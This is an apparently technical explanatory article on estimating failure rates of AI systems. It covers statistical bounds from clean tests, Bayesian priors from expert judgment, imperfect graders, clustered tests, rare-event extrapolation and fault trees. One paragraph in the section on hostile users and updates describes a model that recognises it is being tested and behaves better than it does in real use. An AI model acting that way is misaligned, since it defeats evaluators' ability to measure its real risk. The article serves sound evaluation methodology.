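# Combining expert elicitation with test data to estimate failure rates of AI systems

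## Failure rates and the limits of testing

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per hour for an aircraft computer, per mile for a driverless car, or per 100,000 conversations for a chatbot. Engineers and regulators want an estimate before the system enters service, and the simplest way to get one is to test the system and count its failures. This works well for systems that fail often, but few test programmes are long enough to produce even one failure in a system that should fail less than once in ten thousand or a million uses. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and software industries have therefore combined test results with the probability judgments of people who know the system, which they collect through a documented procedure called expert elicitation. They usually combine the two using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given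 new evidence.

Suppose the developers of an AI system that answers questions from the public run 3,000 test conversations before release, randomly chosen to represent the conversations real users will have. They check each conversation for a particular kind of serious error and find none. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which studies kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen, simulates a thousand evaluations with the same sample size, 3,000 sessions each.

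Each conversation here is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the system has to act. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand in real use. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. When exposure is measured in conversations, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is a failure rate of 100 per 100,000 conversations. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends using a rate for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, and a failure probability for one that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shut-down system.

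### What a clean test supports

Suppose that the 3,000 conversations are independent of one another and that p is the same for each. The system gets through one conversation without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which the luck would have a probability of only 5%:

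(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the zero-failure bound. For n = 3,000, it is 1 in 1,000. This is a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that any system with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The true failure probability may be far lower, but we can't tell how much lower from a test with no failures.

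Halving the bound on the failure probability requires twice as many tests. The last column of this table gives the chance that a system with the stated failure probability would pass all 3,000 tests. It shows that 3,000 tests do little to distinguish good systems from very good ones.

| Failure probability | Clean tests needed for a 95% bound | Clean tests needed for a 99% bound | Chance of passing 3,000 tests |
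|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 99.7% |

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear utility that offered its regulator a statistical test of the software meant to shut down a reactor. To support a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. A single failure would have raised the required total to 6,636 demands, even if the utility had been willing to leave the fault in place.

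AI researchers use the same formula. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models turned plain-English descriptions into a formal design language, and all 604 cases ended without an error. The 95% bound on the failure probability is still about 0.5%, or 3/604. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) goes much further, to evaluations of a million mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistake at all, the reported upper limit was 5.3 in a million. (The multiplier is 5.3 instead of 3 because the level of confidence is stricter.)

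Whether a bound of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much the system is used. At a million conversations a day, it allows up to a thousand serious errors. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity once a model is in public use.

### The infeasibility argument, in aircraft and in cars

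Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to argue against relying on tests at all for the most critical systems. Both were concerned with civil aircraft, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years.

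*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a test would have to run before a highly reliable system failed. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so one copy on a test bench would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

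Redundancy can support a very low estimated failure rate using components that a laboratory can test, but only if those components fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system acts on the majority vote, so that it fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, the vote goes wrong about three times in a million million. At one execution per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than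 independence would predict.

Testing whether versions fail independently requires watching for coincident failures, which are too rare to see. If they occurred once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, describes a bound with a similar limitation. The bound uses failure-free tests of components and does not assume independence, but for a system that fails only when every component fails, it is no better than testing the whole system as a black box. A developer who uses a second model to check the first has the same problem.

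Butler and Finelli's formula allows an exception that matters for AI. The length of the test depends on how many inputs the system receives in service and how fast a tester can run them. Flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, and nobody can change that rate. A system that receives one input a day, and that a tester can exercise ten times a second, could reach the same standard in 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because they were writing about real-time systems. A language model can answer test questions in parallel, around the clock, and for targets such as 1 in 10,000 per conversation, running the necessary 30,000 tests is often practical.

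Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after twenty years and accepted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They argued that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is sound and whether the "oracle", the means of deciding if each output was right, can be trusted. Finding the serious errors in a million open-ended conversations is much harder than marking a million mathematics problems with known answers. They also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, below which no claim was possible. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

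The best-known later version of the calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). *Driving to Safety* calculates how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

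Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has since driven on this scale, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But it drove them in commercial service, after the release decision that the calculation was meant to inform. Its cars also had crashes, including about 0.01 per million miles with serious injury or death by the company's count, against a human benchmark of 0.21. Because that figure combines deaths and serious injuries, it cannot be compared directly with the 2016 target. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

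### Starting from near-ignorance

A confidence bound is awkward to act on because it describes how a test would turn out if p had a certain value, whereas a regulator wants to know how probable the various values of p are, given the test results. Bayes' theorem gives those probabilities, but it requires a prior, which is the probability distribution that the analyst gives to p before counting the test results. *Bayesian Statistics* (Botts, 2024), a review for reliability engineers, explains the calculation. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of p. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the likelihood is (1 − p)^3000. Rescaling the product so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution of p given the tests. A range that contains p with a stated probability, such as 95%, is called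 a credible interval.

The price is the prior. Somebody has to choose it, and a natural first thought is to choose one that expresses no opinion. Littlewood and Strigini tried this for a program that runs continuously and has worked for t₀ hours without failing. They gave every possible failure rate λ equal weight. The likelihood of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀), so the posterior is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that posterior gives

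P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we know almost nothing about a system's failure rate before testing, then after t₀ hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running another t₀ hours without one. To establish a median time to failure of a billion hours, we would therefore need to observe a billion failure-free hours first.

The version for demands is almost identical. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing, then after n clean tests the probability of m further clean demands is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The AI system with 3,000 clean conversations has a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000 without a failure, and a 9% chance of getting through the next 30,000. The developers can be 99% sure of seeing no failure for only the next 30 conversations.

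Littlewood and Wright think requirements should be stated as this kind of prediction rather than as a bound. Being 99% confident that a reactor's protection software fails less than once in 1,000 demands leaves a 1% chance that it is worse, possibly much worse, and the bound doesn't show how much that 1% contributes to the danger. In their example, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the software meets the 1-in-1,000 target, but 99% confidence of surviving only 46 more demands.

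The uniform prior nearly reproduces the classical bound; in the reactor case the two methods differ by exactly one demand. But it is a strange description of anyone's real opinion. It implies, before any test, a 99.9% probability that the system fails more often than once in 1,000 demands, and an even chance that it fails more than half the time. No competent developer would believe this of a system ready for final testing, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that the corresponding prior in their example is unrealistic.

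### What expert judgment adds, and the objection to it

Experts who built or studied the AI system know things that the 3,000 conversations do not show, such as how earlier versions behaved in use, how the developers trained and checked this one, and which kinds of question have caused trouble. Littlewood and Strigini mention experience with similar systems and the record of the development method as possible sources of prior belief. Botts explains that engineers have a practical reason to use priors, because tests of sophisticated systems are expensive and many modern systems never fail during them, so classical statistics has little failure data to work with. A prior that puts more weight on small values of p can support a stronger conclusion from the same failure-free test.

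The objection is that the strength of the conclusion may come almost entirely from the prior. An expert might be sure that the failure probability is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and think the two equally likely. The system then passes all 3,000 of its tests. It would do so with probability 0.74 if the failure probability were 1 in 10,000, and 0.997 if it were 1 in a million, so the expert's probability for the lower failure rate rises only from 50% to 57%. An expert who began at 95% would end at about 96%, and presenting that 96% as the result of "testing combined with expert judgment" would amount to presenting the expert's opinion with a small correction.

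Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a median time to failure of a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have essentially believed it before the test. In one example, the assessor already gave the program a 45.8% probability of surviving a million hours, and the test raised it to 50%. In another, the starting probability was 49.9%. They allowed that strong priors could be legitimate, but wrote that such priors "must, of course, have a scientific foundation."

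Foundations of that kind are hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten systems and all ten met their reliability target. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the eleventh will also meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, leaving a one in twelve chance that it will not. This calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance for software. They thought that combining such a record with a long failure-free test would justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

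Some engineers conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected considered this a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, while others cited the 1993 arguments to defend certifying software on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini seem right to reply to both groups that anyone who argues that one set of practices gives better assurance than another is already arguing about the probability of failure, and that it is better to do so openly. Another response is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let assessors assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate lines of defence behind it.

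The objection matters more the further the claim goes beyond what the tests support. The tests alone support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the AI system at 95% confidence. To claim 1 in 2,000 at the same confidence, an assessor needs the experts' knowledge to substitute for about 3,000 more conversations without a failure. A well-documented record of a closely similar system might plausibly do that. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, the experts' knowledge would have to substitute for 27,000 more conversations, and for one in a million, nearly 3 million. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this burden by having the assessor state only a few beliefs and assume the worst about the rest, but those beliefs still need evidence of their own.

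## Defining the failure and collecting tests that represent use

The bound of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean conversations is justified only if the conversations are a random sample of real use, the grader caught every serious error, and the developers release the system they tested. So before testing starts, an assessor has to write down what counts as a failure, who or what will grade the outputs, what the unit of exposure is, how people will use the system, and which version the estimate covers.

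*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support chatbot. The company will accept one version of the chatbot, for billing disputes only, if the 95% upper bound on its probability of a serious failure is below 2.5% per conversation. Zhao made up the 2.5% for illustration, and about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough to support it. A conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, goes to a human, gives up or reaches a limit on turns. Serious failures might include giving wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. The company also has to decide whether handing the customer to a human counts as a success, because a chatbot that hands over every dispute will never give wrong advice.

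Many AI tests are instead meant to find faults so that developers can fix them. Testers choose hard or suspicious cases for this purpose, so the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

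### How the definition of failure moves the rate

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent the same 90 prompts to several models 100 times each and had another model, GPT-4o mini, label every response. Two of the models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. In a conventional test with three responses per prompt they had scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. The 9,000 responses from each gave very different failure rates, which also depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

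| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma almost never produced nonsense, but 14% of its responses neither gave harmful content nor clearly refused. GPT-OSS nearly always refused but produced incoherent text 6% of the time. The middle definition is stricter than it looks, because Broadwater told the grader to fail any response that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if the response was safe or academic in tone. A company worried about dangerous instructions would use the definition in the first row, which gives Gemma a failure rate less than a third of that under either of the other two.

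Broadwater's figures per 100,000 queries apply only to requests like those tested, which were five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons, in a safety benchmark. If only one real query in 1,000 resembled these prompts, Gemma's 5,361 harmful responses would fall to about five per 100,000 queries of all kinds.

### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands a system meets in use. Software engineers have long used the idea, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply it to language models by dividing use into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains within them. If category k makes up a share wₖ of real use and the system fails on a fraction pₖ of it, the overall failure probability is

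p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

One evaluation included two sets of reading-comprehension questions, on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the easier set and 10% resemble the harder one, the model would fail on about 13% of them. With those shares reversed, it would fail on about 41%. Testers can still run extra tests in the categories that worry them, as long as they then weight each category's failure rate by its share of real use.

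Those shares usually come from logs of an earlier version or a limited trial, and the logs may be small. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates failure probabilities for teams of AI agents, accounts for this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives each share a range instead of a single value. If m of the M logged demands fall into a category, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2, if a log of 98 conversations contains no legal questions, their share is between 0 and 2%. If a log of 9,998 conversations contains none, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.02%.

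A profile is incomplete if the logs contain kinds of request that the tests lack, and it is shifting if the overall failure rate changes while the rate within each category stays the same. But the categories can be too coarse to reveal a change that matters. Zhao cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the system under test. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer less than once in a million times, but 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A test set with one standard wording per question would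 not reveal this difference.

### Hostile users, updates, recognised tests and agents

An ordinary user's next question may depend a little on the last answer, but a hostile user's depends on it entirely because the aim is to find a request that works. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, 74% did so at least once. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success, and whoever finds a better wording can share it. In field data, attacks tend to appear as bursts of similar requests, often from the same accounts. Zhao treats security as needing its own argument, separate from the reliability claim, which seems right because no fixed profile can describe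 people who change their behaviour in response to the system.

Updates to the system are easier to detect. Zhao's definition of the tested version includes the model's weights, its hidden instructions, the documents it can look up, its filters, and the rules that route queries between models. A change to any of these can make old tests misleading. Chen and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Developers can rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version and look for a jump in the failure rate. If they have also changed the grader, they should regrade the old outputs with the new one so they can tell whether the system or the grader caused the jump.

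A harder problem is that a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Suppose that the AI system recognises 90% of its tests and never fails on those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean conversations are then informative, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the clean run provides no evidence about real use. The model may be most likely to recognise the contrived scenarios that testers write to provoke the worst failures, so recognition could distort the estimates most for the most serious failures. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, and a clean record looks the same whether or not the model recognises its tests. Signs of recognition include remarks in the model's written reasoning about being tested, and lower failure rates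 on invented prompts than on comparable real ones. OpenAI has measured test recognition as part of a simulation of deployment.

An agent carries out a task in many steps, so its failures can be counted per step or per task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of error at each. About 18% of tasks will contain at least one error if the errors are independent, but only 1% will if they always occur together. *More Agents, More Reliable?* treats one complete input to the whole workflow as the demand, so the result includes any dependence between steps. This works as long as each task starts afresh, because an agent that carries notes or files from one task to the next can carry mistakes too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to sessions without memory of earlier ones. Dependence between tasks shows up as runs of failures, and in results that change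 when testers reset the agent between tasks.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

People cannot read a million conversations, so testers often have a language model grade them. Zhao notes that such graders can favour longer answers, or answers that resemble their own. Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure probability is p, the grader flags a fraction

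f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real failures that it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for narrowing it by choosing which examples to label by hand.

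When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures it flags. Suppose that the AI system fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures, but also 1% of the 99,900 good conversations, which is 999. The raw failure rate is then 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is real. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.001.

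But this correction works only if we know the specificity almost exactly. If the testers had measured it as 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected failure probability would have been negative. They would need about 38,000 hand-labelled acceptable conversations to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, far more than the 3,000 in the test.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies how the correction breaks down when graders are weak. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², where J is the denominator Se + Sp − 1, so halving J quadruples the variance. J can also differ between the models under test. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one calibration for both models could make the more accurate model appear worse with high confidence, which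 is a reason to recalibrate the grader after each major update. When graders give different verdicts on the same output, the estimated rate describes the system and the grader together, as Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*.

For serious and rare failures, it is usually better to have a person read every flagged conversation. In the example, the grader would flag about 33 of the 3,000 conversations, which a person could read in an afternoon. If none of them is a real failure, the testers only have to account for failures the grader missed. The zero-failure bound becomes 3/(n × Se), which is 1 in 900 with a sensitivity of 90% but 1 in 300 with a sensitivity of 30%, so the testers still need a good estimate of sensitivity. They may have to estimate it from failures they planted themselves, which a grader may catch more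 easily than failures nobody thought of.

### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose the developers produced their 3,000 conversations by writing 300 templates and making ten variants of each, changing names, places and details. If the system handles one variant well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated conversations would.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one village. They measure the loss by the design effect, which is the variance of the estimate from the clustered sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the formula

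design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If ρ is 0, two variants of one template are no more alike in their results than any other two tests. If it is 1, all the variants of a template pass or fail together. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 tests then carry about as much information as 3,000/5.5 = 545 independent ones, and the zero-failure bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180.

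Repeating the same prompt is an extreme case of clustering. If the correlation within Broadwater's prompts were 0.5, the 9,000 responses from each model would carry as much information as about 178 independent ones, and even unlimited repeats could not raise that number above 180. The estimates may be precise for those 90 prompts but are much less precise for new prompts from the same categories. When comparing temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are, Broadwater calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for the clustering. Kher and colleagues estimate results only for a fixed set of prompts, so repeats are more useful to them. They give each prompt its own probability distribution and assign further runs to the prompts whose results are most uncertain. On two agent benchmarks, this reduced the number of runs needed by over 40%.

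When a test produces no failures, the figure of 545 is only a rough guide. Every template has the same result, so the data contain no information about ρ, and the developers have to use a value from more common failures or guess. The figure would still be rough if they had the correct value, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability that every test passes. That probability can differ greatly between two systems with the same p and the same ρ.

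Suppose that a small fraction of templates, 2p, involve a defect that makes the system fail half the time, and that the system never fails on the others. The correlation is about 0.5. Ten variants of an affected template will almost certainly expose the defect, so the chance of a clean run is about (1 − 2p)^300, the same as for 600 independent tests. Suppose instead that half of all failures come from templates on which the system always fails, and the other half are scattered at random. The correlation is again about 0.5, but each variant is now another chance to catch a scattered failure, so the clean run is equivalent to about 1,650 independent tests. If variants always pass or fail together, it is equivalent to only 300. The same 3,000 clean tests could therefore support a bound anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 550. Without evidence about how failures cluster, the developers should count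 each template as one test and claim 1 in 100, although theorems on dependent tests can sometimes justify a tighter bound.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Counting passes and failures discards information, because the system may have come much closer to failing in some conversations than in others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds with the bad behaviour. Even if no test produces a failure, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest can indicate what to expect from a much larger number of queries.

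The method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q). It plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under certain conditions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should reach, even if the test contained only 1,000.

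A straight line on this scale means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln q has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability will be about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

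Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used an extreme-value method on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

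The forecast depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data, and on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the test must contain the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, so the line will describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred of them.

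Schwarzer and Niekum used the method to forecast the risk that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tested. This is more worrying than the mixed errors that Jones and colleagues found, because random noise in the highest scores usually pushes the forecast up. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst scores fall on the line. In one experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold, but they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

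A good fit to the test data does not provide much reassurance either. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a related method to measure how quickly the most toxic outputs become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the shape of the tail considerably, and a standard test of fit did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was 30 times smaller. The first estimate used the 100 highest scores in each condition, whereas Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest.

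Other researchers make rare failures happen more often and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 attempts and the original would give it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can go badly wrong if the original model fails in some way that the altered model rarely does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such answers that turn up then count for so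 much that the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that search for inputs instead of outputs, which often find no input that triggers the rarest failures and so return an estimate of zero.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end badly. This removes the need for an altered model, but testers still have to choose the prompts. Angell and colleagues used small existing sets of prompts chosen because they sometimes cause failures, and left it to future work to model the ordinary prompts that make up most real use.

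## Splitting the estimate into parts for experts and tests

A failure too rare to see in testing may consist of steps that are each common enough to test. Suppose the AI system that answers questions from the public could tell someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. For that to happen, a user has to ask about a dose, the model has to get it wrong, and a filter that checks the answers has to miss the mistake. The developers find from their logs that 1 conversation in 100 includes a question about a dose. When they test the model on such questions alone, it gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 500. When they plant dangerous answers, the filter misses 1 in 20. The probability that a conversation ends with a dangerous dose is then

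1/100 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000,000

The developers would need about 20 million random conversations to see 20 of these failures directly. If they tested the steps separately, they would get about 20 wrong doses from 10,000 dose questions and about 20 misses from 400 planted errors. If the logs are large, the product of the estimates has a standard error of about a third of its value, which is good enough for most decisions.

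### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment, and the calculation above follows one path through an event tree. An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the question about a dose, and branches wherever something can go right or wrong. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives that path's probability.

Analysts build a fault tree in the opposite direction, starting from the unwanted outcome and working back to its causes. They join causes that must all occur with an AND gate, and causes that are each sufficient with an OR gate. In the example, a dangerous dose reaches the user if the model errs AND the filter lets the answer through. The filter lets it through if it fails to recognise the mistake OR is out of service. If those two causes are independent and have probabilities of 4% and 1%, the OR gate gives

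1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0496

which is the 1 in 20 used above. A fault tree also shows which combinations of failures are just sufficient to cause the outcome. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Here there are two, and both include an error by the model, so making the model more accurate would help with either.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Nobody had a useful record of reactor meltdowns, but engineers did have records of pump and valve failures. Where no such records exist, experts can estimate the probabilities. In the AI example, they might have to judge how often a newly built filter will be out of service, or how often a user who receives a dangerous dose will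 take it.

### Estimating the failure rate by stratum

The first branch of an event tree often divides use into kinds, or strata, such as questions about doses and everything else. The overall failure probability is then the same weighted sum as for the operational profile. Each stratum's share of use comes from logs or experts, and its failure probability comes from tests.

Suppose 1% of the AI system's conversations are with people in a mental-health crisis. It fails in 1 in 20 of these, and in 1 in 10,000 of the everyday conversations that make up the rest. The total is

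0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0006

or 60 failures per 100,000 conversations, of which 50 come from the 1% of users in crisis. If the developers draw their 3,000 tests in proportion to use, only 30 will be crisis conversations, with one or two failures among them. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from those 30 tests. The table compares this plan with one that tests 540 crisis conversations.

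| | Everyday | Crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations of all kinds | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Standard error with 2,970 everyday and 30 crisis tests | 18 | 40 | 44 |
| Standard error with 2,460 everyday and 540 crisis tests | 20 | 9 | 22 |

Moving 510 tests to the crisis stratum halves the standard error. Without moving them, the same reduction would take about four times as many tests in total. The figure of 540 comes from a standard result in survey sampling. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the stratum's share of use and p its failure probability. The developers don't know p in advance, so they have to estimate it from a small first round of tests or an expert's guess. A bad guess makes the overall estimate less precise but does not bias it.

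Testers using the second plan have to reweight the results, because the system would fail about 27 of the 3,000 tests. That is a raw failure rate of 0.9%, 15 times the rate in use.

Oversampling helps less if every test passes. With tests in proportion to use, 3,000 conversations without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 100 failures per 100,000. With the second plan, the bound rises to about 120, because the plan includes fewer everyday tests and all the remaining risk could lie in everyday conversations. To benefit from the extra crisis tests, the developers need some other reason to believe that everyday conversations are safe. Experts may be able to defend that belief, for instance from the record of an earlier version.

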